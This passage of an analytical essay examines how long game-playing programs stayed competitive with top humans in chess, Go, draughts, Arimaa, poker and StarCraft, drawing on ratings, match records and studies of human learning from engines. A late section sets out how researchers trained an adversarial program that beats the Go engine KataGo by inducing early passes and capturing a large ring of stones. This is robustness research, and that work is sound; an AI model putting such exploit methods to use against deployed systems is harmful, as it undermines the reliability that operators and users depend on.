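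Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level, which Hippke puts at 2850, when limited to 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486 desktop computer from 1994 could execute 70 million. With modern software, an ordinary computer would therefore have matched the champion in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory and eleven or twelve years before desktop programs did so on the SSDF list. By this measure, the quality of the programs held desktop machines back for the next decade.

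The date is uncertain by about two years, because processors came out at different times, and the estimates of computing power could be off by 20% to 50%. Hippke also kept memory constant, which may make the oldest machines look stronger than they were. The modern engine's largest advantage was equivalent to a little over ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The advantage shrank on very slow computers, where no program can do much.

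These results also show that search speed only loosely determines strength. In benchmarks, Stockfish 8 examines about 1,000 positions a second on a 386 computer from 1989 and about 6,200 on a Pentium from 1995, so the 486 probably falls in between. The line that Thompson and colleagues fitted gives a program at those speeds a rating between 1800 and 2000, at least 850 points below what Stockfish 8 achieved. For Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, the same line gives a rating of about 3090, about 240 points above Regan's estimate.

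The return on hardware also varies for a single engine. In a follow-up a year later, Hippke found that doubling Stockfish 8's time from 45 to 90 seconds a game on a modern processor added only 14 points. Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, gained 303 points when it examined 4,000 positions a move instead of 2,000, but only 79 when it examined 4 million instead of 2 million. Near the rating of the best human players, it gained roughly 130 points per doubling. The return near the champion's level matters most for dating the crossing, and it may be quite different from an average over sixty years of programs.

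### Go, and programs that learn

Go programs gain a similar amount from extra computing power, on average. Thompson and colleagues found 246 points per tenfold increase, based on 104 observations since 1990. Computing power in Go grew by 95% a year, far faster than in chess, so it accounts for about 71 of the 84 points that programs gained each year. This split is open to the same objection as the one for chess, and the evidence for it is weaker because computing power explains only about half of the variation. The ratings are also less direct, since Thompson and colleagues worked them out from the ranks of a program's human opponents and the number of handicap stones (extra stones that the weaker side places before play starts).

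Grace reports controlled tests on three Go programs that choose moves by simulating many continuations of the game. In the middle of the range, a program beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65% of the time, or roughly 100 rating points per doubling, so the rating rises with the logarithm of the amount of search, as in chess. The gain again became smaller with repeated doublings. One of the programs, Pachi, gained less when its search ran on several separate computers that could not share memory quickly.

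Software made a large difference here too. MoGo, a leading program in 2008, needed only 64 simulations per move to play about as well as the weaker program FatMan did with 1,024. That factor of 16 is four doublings, or about 400 points, though the real advantage could be smaller because a MoGo simulation may take more computation.

Programs that use neural networks need computing power to train the network as well as to play. Hippke notes that creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing power than running it. In Hippke's tests, Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, reached a rating of about 3000 on a Pentium 200, but Stockfish 8 needed only about half the computing power to reach the same level. Very old computers may not be able to run such a network at all.

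Growth in training compute is therefore not comparable to the 38% a year in chess, which is growth in the number of positions a machine examines each second during a game. The closest thing to training compute in Thompson and colleagues' data is their figure for programs that predict protein shapes, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold. They multiplied the number of processors by their speed and running time, and their fitted trend, based on only five programs, is growth of 145% a year. At chess's 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth would add 94 points a year. But 242 points is the return on faster search during play, and the return on more training could be higher or lower.

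A model for such programs needs separate terms for the two kinds of computing power:

m = a × c + b × d + s

Here b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in training compute adds, and d is the number of tenfold increases per year. A developer pays for training once, and the program then plays better in every later game, so it can gain hundreds of points between two matches even if the hardware it plays on stays the same.

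## How fast the best humans improve

The other rate in the model, h, is the best human's yearly gain. The simplest estimate comes from the highest ratings people have reached. Bobby Fischer peaked at 2785 in 1972, Kasparov at 2851 in 1999 and Carlsen at 2882 in 2014. That is 97 points in 42 years, or a little over 2 points a year.

People may have improved much faster than this. Ratings measure only relative strength, so they would not change if all grandmasters improved at the same pace. The scale may also drift. Regan mentions suspicions of "rating inflation", but nobody has proved it. Only Kasparov and Kramnik had reached 2800 by 2003, and Regan later counted 11 players who had. Ratings alone cannot show whether the top players got stronger or the scale shifted.

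Whether h must include general human improvement depends on where the machine's rating comes from. If a program earns its rating in games against people, general improvement among people already holds that rating down, so h only has to cover how fast the best human improves relative to other players, which is about 2 points a year. Ratings from games between engines, such as those on the SSDF list, don't reflect general human improvement, so it has to be measured separately.

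### Judging moves instead of results

In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the program Crafty to check the moves in every world championship match. They skipped the first twelve moves of each game and compared the rest with Crafty's choices after a 12-ply search. Searching to a fixed depth holds a game from 1900 to the same standard as one from 2000, so players from different generations can be compared. Crafty was probably weaker than some of the champions, but Guid and Bratko later repeated the work with other engines, including the much stronger Rybka 3.

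Regan builds on this work by estimating playing strength from the quality of moves, and calls the estimates intrinsic performance ratings. He used Rybka 3 to analyse thousands of games by players rated between 1600 and 2700, then fitted a model that links players' errors to their ratings. He leaves out the first eight moves, repeated positions, and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead. The margins in the table are two standard errors either way.

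| Match | Human's intrinsic rating | Machine's intrinsic rating | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, Kasparov and Deep Blue | 2610 ± 235 | 2915 ± 200 | 2 out of 6 |
| 1997, Kasparov and Deep Blue | 2585 ± 260 | 2850 ± 190 | 3½ out of 6 |
| 2002, Kramnik and Deep Fritz | 2885 ± 155 | 3055 ± 140 | 4 out of 8 |
| 2003, Kasparov and Deep Junior | 2750 ± 305 | 2855 ± 275 | 3 out of 6 |
| 2003, Kasparov and X3D Fritz | 2475 ± 395 | 2955 ± 175 | 2 out of 4 |
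| 2006, Kramnik and Deep Fritz | 2740 ± 265 | 2985 ± 160 | 4 out of 6 |

Kasparov's two estimates for 2003 differ by 275 points, far more than his strength could have changed in a year. The estimate from his 1997 match, based on 205 moves, has a margin of error of 260 points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of moves, so measuring his strength to within 30 points would take about 75 times as many moves, or roughly 450 games. A single match is therefore too short to measure a human gain of a few points a year.

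The machines have the higher intrinsic rating in all six matches, even though they lost one and drew three. Regan warns that the method really measures similarity to Rybka 3, and that it measures accuracy more than the problems a player sets the opponent. An engine is likely to choose more of Rybka's moves than an equally strong person would, so the method probably favours machines.

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, used a much larger sample, 11.6 million moves from the games of the top 20 players in each year from 1985 to 2021, along with the top 20 juniors and the top 20 players over 65. About half of the moves are their opponents'. Bilalić and colleagues compared moves 11 to 60 of each game with the choices of Stockfish 16. Their main measure, accuracy, is 100% when a player always chooses the engine's move.

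Bilalić and colleagues describe the improvement as mostly steady over four decades. But their fitted curves for the top 20 are flat until the mid to late 1990s, rise until the early 2010s, then level off and dip at the end. Juniors improved sharply in the late 1990s, when strong engines and the internet became widely available. Bilalić and colleagues also cite Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, who studied world champions and their opponents up to 2014 and found steady improvement that sped up in the mid to late 1990s.

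The top players' accuracy correlates at 0.75 with the rating of the best engine available each year. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two quantities that rise over the same 37 years will be correlated. Accuracy also depends on the positions, and quiet games with few difficult choices could raise it without any gain in skill. The study also does not convert accuracy into rating points, so it shows that the best players improved but does not give a value for h.

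### The deadlock of 2003

Games between people and machines avoid this problem because they directly measure how fast one side improves relative to the other. In *Man vs Machine*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2003) used such games to argue that computers might never overtake the best grandmasters. The article was the first of five he wrote around the time of Kasparov's match against X3D Fritz.

Sonas looked for every non-blitz game between a program on state-of-the-art hardware and an opponent rated 2700 or higher. The last seven events with such games, played over five years, had all ended in ties. He estimated that a decade earlier the top grandmasters had been about 300 rating points stronger than the top computers, enough to win a hundred-game match by roughly 85 to 15.

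Sonas's second ChessBase article used 742 games from the previous fifteen years between FIDE-rated players and programs that were among the eight best of their time. He calculated the programs' performance rating, the rating at which their actual score would have been the expected one, for each three-year period. This rating rose by about 30 points a year, but all of the recent gain came from games against opponents rated below 2550. Grandmasters rated between 2550 and 2700 were still scoring 35% to 40%, as they had a few years earlier, which corresponds to a rating 70 to 110 points below the programs'.

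He concluded that the top computers and the top 20 grandmasters did not differ measurably in strength or in how fast they were improving. He wrote that the two might well still be deadlocked in ten years.

Sonas explained why in the third article. Sonas (2003) calculated in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* that programs on the SSDF list gained about 70 points a year, about 40 from new hardware and 30 from better software. He thought much of this gain would not carry over to games against people. A program that searches 17 moves deep has a large advantage over one that searches 15, because it sees everything the other sees and more. The two extra moves matter less against a person, since people do not look nearly that far ahead. Programmers could also play thousands of games against older commercial programs to find weaknesses in those programs' opening libraries, which would help little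 against a grandmaster.

Sonas also thought that people could remove weaknesses from their play against computers, such as fatigue. Computers' scores improved over the course of one-on-one matches but not tournaments. In the last article of the series, *Putting his money where his stats are* (2003), he estimated that Kasparov would play 40 points worse in the third and fourth games of a match than in the first two, and 130 points worse in the fifth and sixth. He thought fatigue was the likelier cause, though players might also be using up their prepared openings. Grandmasters could therefore improve their results by agreeing only to short matches.

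The other weakness was a liking for sacrifices. Sonas (2003), in *How (not) to play chess against computers*, compared how often 30 players gave up material and won against people of similar strength. Grandmasters averaged 10% or 11% of their games. Yasser Seirawan, John van der Wiel and Joel Benjamin won this way in 7% to 9% of their games, and they had done considerably better against computers than their ratings suggested. Kasparov, Judit Polgar and Alexander Shabalov did so at least twice as often, and they had played at least 200 points below their ratings against computers. Sonas expected grandmasters to adapt, since they could practise against a strong program at home. He acknowledged that programmers were adapting too, by tuning programs to play well against people.

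### The SSDF's 100-point correction

Sonas's best evidence that engine ratings overstated progress against people came from the SSDF. The association had set the level of its list using 337 tournament games between computers and Swedish players from 1987 to 1991, and then left it unchanged. By 2000 the best programs were doing worse against people than the list implied. In August 2000 the association's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, announced that it would lower every rating by 100 points.

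Karlsson did not know the cause but suggested that people had learned to play against computers, that Swedish ratings differed from FIDE ratings, or that games between engines spread ratings too widely. If human learning was the only cause, people gained about 11 rating points a year on computers between 1991 and 2000, and less if the other causes contributed.

The correction relied on about 100 games from 1997 to 2000, against people whose average rating was below 2400. Sonas pointed out that computers had done unusually well in that period. Their performance rating rose from 2444 in 1995–1997 to 2647 in 1998–2000, but by only another 62 points in 2001–2003, while the best programs on the SSDF list gained about 200 points. He therefore thought that the list had drifted upwards again and that programs rated above 2800 were overrated.

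### Why the forecast failed

In June 2005, less than two years after Sonas's articles, the chess machine Hydra beat the world's seventh-ranked player, Michael Adams, by 5½–½. Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz the following year. The SSDF ratings that Sonas considered too high were more accurate than his forecast.

His results were consistent with a growing machine advantage. If the gap moved by 30 points a year for five years, from −75 to +75, the machine's expected score would rise from 39% to 61%, or from 2.4 points to 3.6 in a six-game match. A match that short could easily end level, but seven level events in a row would be surprising even between equals. If half the games were draws, a six-game match between equals would end level only about 23% of the time. Luck or cautious play probably helped. A reader commenting on the first article noted that the people operating Junior, not the program,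 had accepted a draw from Kasparov in 2003.

The split at 2550 also left few games in each group. If the programs had played 50 games against the stronger group in each three-year period, the margin of error on the change in the programs' rating would be about 110 points either way. With 100 games it would be almost 80. A gain of 30 points a year, or 90 over three years, could easily go undetected in such a sample.

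The larger mistake was to treat a difference he could not measure as zero and extend it for ten years. His own figures supported a different conclusion. In November 2003 he estimated Fritz's strength at 2760 and Kasparov's at 2830. At the 30 points a year he had found over all 742 games, Fritz would have closed that gap in 2.3 years, by early 2006. AI Impacts also places the crossing in 2006.

He also treated a one-time human gain as a lasting rate of improvement. Avoiding unsound sacrifices or playing shorter matches improves a player's results against computers only once, but the machines kept getting stronger. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* attributed their results in 2005 to programmers learning to counter anti-computer strategies and to the retirement of Kasparov, the highest-rated player in history.

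### What people learned from machines

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov described how computers changed chess. He thought chess computers affect how well people play, whereas cars do not help anyone run faster. He therefore found it misleading to compare human chess with footraces, which people still hold although cars are faster.

The best estimate of the size of this effect comes from a Cold War difference in access to chess computers, which went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compares players in the two regions from 1970 to 2000, using a sample of over 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games. Before 1977 the ratings of the two groups followed the same trend. Western players then pulled ahead, and their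 lead disappeared after 1989.

Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points on average. Against a previously equal opponent, that raises a player's expected score from 50% to 51.6%. The effect of training with a computer was probably larger, because Gaessler and Piezunka knew only whether a player's region had chess computers, not whether the player used one. Players improved more with White, which fits the idea that they learned by training against computers, because early chess computers were better opponents when they played Black. The players also became worse at punishing human blunders, which they rarely saw in training.

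Chess computers helped only players weaker than the computers themselves, so the world's best could learn almost nothing from them in the 1980s. That changed in the 1990s. Fischer's record as the youngest grandmaster, set in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, stood until 1991, when Polgar beat it by two months. By 2002, according to Bilalić and colleagues, the record was 12 years and 7 months. Young players were learning much faster, though the internet and game databases probably contributed as much as engines did. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best chess players up to 2021.

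In Go, the effect was much clearer. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. They used the Go program KataGo to estimate how much lower each move left the player's chance of winning than KataGo's preferred move would have. Decision quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016. The average gain was about 0.6 percentage points per move, and 1.1 points for the move in each game that first departed from all earlier games, so players were both trying new ideas and choosing better ones.

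Professionals did more than memorize the program's moves. About 40% of their moves matched KataGo's choice, and the other 60% also improved. The quality of moves 21 to 50 rose too, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21.

Go professionals improved by studying with AI programs rather than by watching AlphaGo play. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The moves hardly improved after AlphaGo's victory, but improved markedly after October 2017, when the free program Leela Zero came out. Leela Zero let players explore any position and see how the program would answer each alternative. Almost all the gain was in the first 50 moves. Professionals who could not use the programs because they were doing military service did not improve.

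It is less certain why Leela Zero helped. Shin and his co-authors think players learned from seeing the program's reasoning. The essayist Henrik Karlsson suggests they may instead have learned by absorbing large numbers of its moves. Karlsson at first read a graph of these gains as showing that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest had been before AI. He then corrected himself, because the graph shows only the average player, not how much the best players improved.

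The gain also seems to have stopped quickly. Another study of Go, which Bilalić and colleagues summarize, found that quality rose by two percentage points after the release of a free engine and levelled off in less than two years.

### Human and machine gains compared

The Go results convert only very roughly into rating points. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to 18 points of winning chance. Raising an even chance to 68% is worth about 130 rating points. This is probably too high, because KataGo's estimates assume near-perfect play afterwards, and people often lose a small lead. The larger estimate of two percentage points cannot be converted this way, because 30 such gains would raise an even chance above 100%.

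Even 130 points is small next to what the machines gained. At the average rate that Thompson and colleagues found for Go programs, a gain of that size takes about a year and a half, and AlphaGo Zero's lead over the best human is about ten times that gain.

For chess, the yearly gains are as follows.

| What improved | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| The highest human rating | 1972–2014 | 2 |
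| Western players, through access to chess computers (Gaessler and Piezunka) | 1977–1989 | 1 |
| People in general, if their learning explains the whole SSDF correction | 1991–2000 | 11 |
| Programs in games against people (ChessBase) | 1988–2003 | 30 |
| Programs on the ratings of Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | 38 |
| The top program on the SSDF list (Grace) | 1985–2007 | 50 |

Subtracting the 11 points from the SSDF list's 50 leaves 39, close to the 38 that Thompson and colleagues found using games against people for most of their period. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the periods differ and human learning probably explains only part of the correction.

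How much human improvement delays the crossing depends on the rate of machine improvement used in the model. At 38 points a year, human gains of 2 points a year lengthen the competitive window from 27 years to just over 28. At the SSDF's 50 points a year, h has to include both the 11 and the 2, which lengthens the window from 20 years to almost 28, so leaving out human learning would put the end of the contest about seven years too early.

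In the data of Bilalić and colleagues, the best engine rating rose from 2712 in 2002 to 2872 in 2006. The best human rating took 28 years, from 1985 to 2013, to rise by about as much.

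## How long contests stayed close, game by game

The last serious matches on equal terms between leading grandmasters and engines took place from 2002 to 2006, when the best engine's rating rose by 160 points. People and engines played 54 games in the main events of that period, enough to see the balance shift.

### Chess after 1997

Programs had been gaining on grandmasters long before Deep Blue's victory. Between 1989 and 1995 Harvard University organized the Harvard Cup, six contests between strong American players and a group of programs. The programs took 2½ of 16 points in the first contest and 12½ of 36 in the last. Those scores correspond to rating deficits of 293 and 110 points, so the programs gained about 30 points a year, the same rate Sonas later found in his 742 games. At that pace they would have drawn level with the Harvard Cup players around 1999, several years before they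 passed the champion. In July 2000 the program Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 in Dortmund against nine grandmasters with an average rating of 2702.

In October 2002 Kramnik, the world champion, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in Bahrain. He had advantages that Kasparov had lacked in 1997. The programmers froze the code before the match and gave him a copy to practise against for several months. If a game went beyond 56 moves, he could stop overnight and analyse the position with his copy. He won the second and third games by playing quietly for long-term advantages beyond the program's search. He lost the fifth through a blunder, and in the sixth he gave up a piece for an attack and resigned, although later analysis suggested that the program probably could not have forced a win.

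Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in January 2003. In the last game he offered a draw from a decent position and said afterwards that he was afraid of blundering. In November he drew 2–2 with X3D Fritz. Across these two matches and Kramnik's 4–4 draw with Deep Fritz in 2002, the human players scored 9 points out of 18 and won four games.

The results changed quickly after that. In October 2004 three grandmasters lost 8½–3½ to the programs Hydra, Fritz and Deep Junior in Bilbao, although Fritz ran on a notebook computer. In June 2005 Adams drew one game and lost five against Hydra, which used 64 processors. That score corresponds to an Elo rating gap of 417 points, though six games give only a rough estimate. In November 2005 three former FIDE champions lost 8–4 in a second Bilbao event, where Ponomariov won the last known human victory.

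In the 2006 match against Deep Fritz in Bonn, Kramnik again had a copy of the program in advance, and he could see its library of opening moves during play. He drew the first game, which some commentators thought he could have won. In the second he overlooked a threat of checkmate on the next move. He needed a win in the sixth game to draw the match, chose a sharp opening and lost.

Over these four events the machines took 26 of 36 points, equivalent to a rating gap of 166, and people won two games. The real change since 2003 was probably smaller, because Kramnik and Kasparov had played all the games in 2002 and 2003, while the Bilbao teams included weaker players such as Sergey Karjakin, then rated 2576. Karjakin was the only person to win a game in the 2004 event.

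Nobody has since organized a major match on equal terms. The computer scientist Monty Newborn said of another match, "The science is done." In August 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

Ratings give a longer window than matches do. Ken Thompson's machine Belle performed at 2363 in the 1983 US Open, or about 2260 on FIDE's scale. Kasparov was rated 2715 two years later, which puts the gap at about −450, so the window was already open. The top rating on the SSDF list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or 47 points a year. On a straight line between those two figures, it passed 3394, which is 512 points above Carlsen's record, in 2016, ten years after people stopped playing the machines. The window therefore lasted at least 33 years, compared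 with 28 in the two-rate model at long-run average rates. It closed later still if games between engines exaggerate their lead over people.

### The record across games

| Contest | First machine win over a top player | Match win over the champion | Last known human win | Competitive window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1988, over a grandmaster | 1997 | November 2005 | About 1983 to 2016 |
| Draughts (checkers) | 1992 | None over Marion Tinsley; title by forfeit in 1994 | Before the 1995 title match | Never closed |
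| Go | March 2016 | May 2017 | March 2016 in ordinary play | At most about three years |
| Arimaa | 2005, over a chosen defender | 2015, over three chosen defenders | 2015 | Open from about 2004, still open in 2015 |
| StarCraft II | December 2018 | None | No firm date | No common rating scale |
| Two-player poker | 2007 or 2008 with fixed bet sizes | 2015 to 2017, depending on the betting rules | No firm date | Depends on how many hands count as one game |
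| Generals.io | 2026 at the latest | 2026 | September 2026 | Open |

In draughts, most games between strong players are draws, which keeps the score close however good the machine becomes. Marion Tinsley, the dominant player of the previous forty years, beat the program Chinook in 1990 with one win and 13 draws, and in 1992 by four wins to two with 33 draws (Schaeffer 1996, *Marion Tinsley*). Chinook beat Don Lafferty in 1995 with one win and 31 draws (University of Alberta, *Man vs. Machine World Championship*). Chinook scored 46%, 47% and 52% of the points in the three matches, equivalent to Elo gaps of −25, −18 and +11. These gaps are a poor measure of who understood the game better, because a person who knows the theory well enough can draw against any program.

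In poker, luck can hide a difference in skill over one hand but not over thousands. A player who wins 51% of even-money rounds has barely any edge in one round, but will be ahead after 10,000 of them about 98% of the time. How close a contest is therefore depends on how many hands are played. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a history posted on an online forum, describes the main steps. Polaris, a program from the University of Alberta, narrowly lost to two professionals at poker with fixed bet sizes, then beat a team of six. In 2015 another Alberta program, Cepheus, practically solved that form of the game. With unlimited bets, the program Claudico finished behind its professional opponents in 2015, but by a margin that chance could explain. Its successor, Libratus, beat four professionals by a wide margin two years later, in 2017.

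StarCraft II is a strategy video game in which players issue commands in real time. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa 5–0. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the result showed that AlphaStar played at a high professional level, but not that it was the best. The comparison also depends on how fast the program is allowed to issue commands, since a machine can act more quickly than a person can.

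### Arimaa, a game designed to be hard for computers

Arimaa gives a cleaner record than any of these games, because people and programs met every year under nearly the same rules. The computer engineer Omar Syed invented it in 2002, after Kasparov's defeat, to be easy for people to play with a chess set but difficult for machines. A player makes up to four steps in a turn, so a turn has about 17,000 possible moves on average, compared with 30 in chess. Syed offered a prize of at least $10,000, open until 2020, for a program that could beat three chosen human players while running on an ordinary computer. The Arimaa website lists the score of every challenge.

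| Years | Games | Program's share of wins | Gap implied by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | 43 | 7% | −450 |
| 2009–2014 | 54 | 22% | −218 |
| 2015 | 9 | 78% | +218 |

Between the middle of the first period and the middle of the second, the programs gained about 42 rating points a year on the human defenders, close to the long-run rate in chess. At that rate, they would have caught up in 2016 or 2017 and would still have been about 70 points behind in 2015. The program should have won three or four of its nine games that year, but it won seven. A program 70 points weaker than its opponents would do that well only about one time in forty.

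The program was Sharp, by David Wu. His *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* reports that Sharp gained at least 200 rating points against its own older versions before the 2014 contest and another 400 before the 2015 contest. The program that challenged the defenders in 2014 lost 7–2. Adding 400 points to its rating predicts 6.7 wins out of nine, which is close to the 2015 result, even though gains in self-play often shrink against people. Nine games are a small sample, and Sharp's plausible rating lead over the defenders runs from about −70 to +600. Wu thought Sharp had probably needed some luck in the games. He also told Harvard SEAS, his university's engineering school, that one of his experiments that year had led to a huge improvement by luck.

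Most of Sharp's late gain came from better ways of deciding which moves to search deeply and which to skip. In the two-rate model, this gain is a jump J on top of a steady rate, and it brought the crossing forward by one or two years. Without it, a program would probably still have won the prize before the 2020 deadline.

### Go from 2014 to 2017

In early 2014 the Go program Crazy Stone still needed a four-stone head start to beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, 5–0 without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1, which corresponds to a rating gap of 241 points. Lee's win in the fourth game was the last by one of the world's best players against a machine in ordinary play, and it came four days after AlphaGo's first win over such a player. In chess the equivalent dates were 17 years apart.

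In May 2017 AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, does not take this as proof that AlphaGo was stronger. But in October 2017 a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. She argues that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half, and on that basis she dates the crossing to 2017. Her argument assumes that skill is transitive, which calls for some caution because Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among Go programs.

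A score of 89 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of 363 rating points. Thompson and colleagues place the October version, AlphaGo Zero, 1,335 points above the best human, so the May version was about 970 points ahead. The contest had therefore stopped being competitive before Ke Jie played. The competitive period cannot have begun much before 2014, when professionals were still giving programs four-stone handicaps, so it lasted at most about three years. If programs had improved at their average rate since 1990, 84 points a year, it would have lasted twelve years.

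### Years to cross the human range

The research project AI Impacts measured how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human, which is different from the competitive window. It estimates about 49 years for chess (1957 to 2006), more than 30 for Go (before 1987 to 2017), and about 21 for StarCraft, though only to a high professional level. Its *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives about 38 years.

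The evidence for the starting dates is weak. The 1957 figure for chess comes from a chart by Moravec that gives no source, and the early Go levels are informed guesses by a programmer and a Go website. The StarCraft date comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft-playing programs. Even if the starting dates were off by ten years, the contests in the three board games would still have stayed close for decades.

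In January 2015, a year before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Katja Grace of AI Impacts observed in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that chess programs had spent about four decades beating increasingly good players and that Go was following a similar course. Backgammon had taken about two decades. She argued that if most narrow skills cross the human range slowly, a general artificial intelligence should also take some time to go from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher, because combining many gradually improving skills would not make overall ability jump.

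Grace gave two reasons why the lesson might not carry over to general AI. Hardware may have driven most of the progress in board games, while better algorithms or more training data may drive general AI. Human thinking may also gain more from a larger brain than chess programs gain from more hardware. She estimated the human gain from the correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence. Brain size varies by about 10% between people, so a brain of twice the usual size would be seven standard deviations above average, which suggests intelligence about two standard deviations above average. Using a published guess at how intelligence affects chess, she got about 300 rating points per doubling, against 30 to 60 for a chess program. Grace called each of these correlations problematic, and the calculation also extends a pattern among normal brains far beyond the size of any human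 brain that exists.

AlphaGo supports her first reservation. Its sudden gain came from a new method, neural networks that learned to judge positions, and from a great deal of computing power. Programs also improved quickly at image classification. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that the winning programs in an annual competition had an error rate of 28% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012. A Microsoft system reached 4.94% in February 2015, just below the human rate of 5.1%, and by December 2015 the error was 3.6%. The error rate had halved about every 1.7 years, and at that pace programs would take between three and four years to go from twice the human error rate to half of it. Grace had already listed narrow perceptual tasks among her exceptions.

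Much of the apparent conflict comes from where the range begins. AI Impacts starts with a beginner, which makes the range in chess about 2,100 rating points wide. The competitive window is half as wide and extends above and below the champion's level instead of ending there. The third column of the table divides the distance to Rybka's rating of 2902 by 43 points a year, the average pace from 1957 to 2006. The last column uses the dates when machines reached each level.

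| Where the range begins | Rating | Years to 2902 at the average pace | Years from the first machine at that level to 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 49 | 49 (from 1957) |
| Master | 2200 | 16 | 25 (from 1981) |
| Grandmaster | 2500 | 9 | 18 (from 1988) |

The actual times for masters and grandmasters are longer because the first machines to reach those levels were supercomputers or special-purpose hardware, while Rybka ran on an ordinary processor. Even so, machines took 18 years to cross the range if the count starts with a grandmaster, compared with 49 if it starts with a beginner. In Go, the time falls from over 30 years to about 19 months if the count runs from AlphaGo's defeat of Fan Hui to its defeat of Ke Jie. Grace's figures are therefore useful for estimating how long machines will stay between an ordinary person and an expert, but counting from the first professional's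 loss gives a better estimate of how long a champion will stay ahead.

### Matches at odds

When a player has no chance in a level game, a handicap can make the contest close again. In chess, the stronger side starts without a pawn or a piece, or gives up the first move. Go has traditionally used handicap stones. Handicap games can also measure gaps too large for level games to show, because both sides win some of the games. If a person with a handicap scores as well as the engine, the handicap equals the gap in skill, and if the person scores worse, the gap is larger by an amount that can be calculated from the score.

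Rybka began playing handicap matches against grandmasters in 2007. Jaan Ehlvest lost to it when it started without a pawn, and lost again when he had more time, the white pieces and other advantages. Its strongest opponent was Vadim Milov, rated 2705, in September 2008. Milov lost two level games by ½–1½, but won 1½–½ when Rybka gave up a pawn and the first move. He also won 2½–1½ when Rybka gave up the exchange, meaning that it started without a rook and he started without a knight or bishop. Taken at face value, these scores imply that the pawn and move were worth 380 rating points to Milov and the exchange only 280. The exchange is normally the larger handicap, so the matches were too short to measure either.

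Two matches in 2020 give a better idea of the gap. The Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it started without a knight. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, received two pawns and scored 1½ out of 8 in 15-minute games. With these handicaps, Nakamura performed about 255 rating points below the engine, while Smerdon, a weaker player, performed about 280 points above it. The gap in fast chess was therefore worth more than two pawns and less than a knight. Converting this to rating points requires knowing what a pawn is worth between players of unequal strength, which is usually estimated by having engines play each other with the same handicap.

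### A strategy that beats a superhuman program

Go programs had been far too strong for humans to compete with for five years when researchers found a way to beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first circulated in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public.

Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. The attacking program instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network on any position and get the output, but it had no access to the network's internal values. When it looked ahead, it used those outputs to predict KataGo's replies, since its own network would have predicted them poorly. It started from random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began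 to win. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which under the rules used for computer Go ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Because this was arguably a quirk of the scoring, Wang and colleagues changed KataGo so that it could not pass early, and trained a second attacker against the new version. The second attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures it, apparently before KataGo detects the danger. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best human level. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million continuations per move.

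The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker loses to most amateurs. This is the same rock-paper-scissors pattern as in the AlphaGo example, with much larger differences. Wang and colleagues found that the strategy also works against other superhuman programs, and that human experts can learn to use it to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the weakness.

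These results don't change the rating gap, because a person who plays ordinary Go still loses to KataGo almost every time. But the expected score of a person who knows the trick rises from nearly 0 to more than half. Chess players had worked out their anti-computer strategies themselves, whereas a machine found this one by playing a very large number of games against a copy of KataGo that could not adapt. A program rated far above the human champion can therefore still lose regularly to a much weaker player. A claim that people can no longer beat a machine needs evidence beyond the machine's rating, from opponents who have had the time and tools to look for a weakness.

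### Mathematics, programming and Generals.io

In mathematics and programming contests, people and machines work on the same problems instead of playing each other. The result is a place in a ranking, not a rating gap, and it depends heavily on who marks the machine's work.

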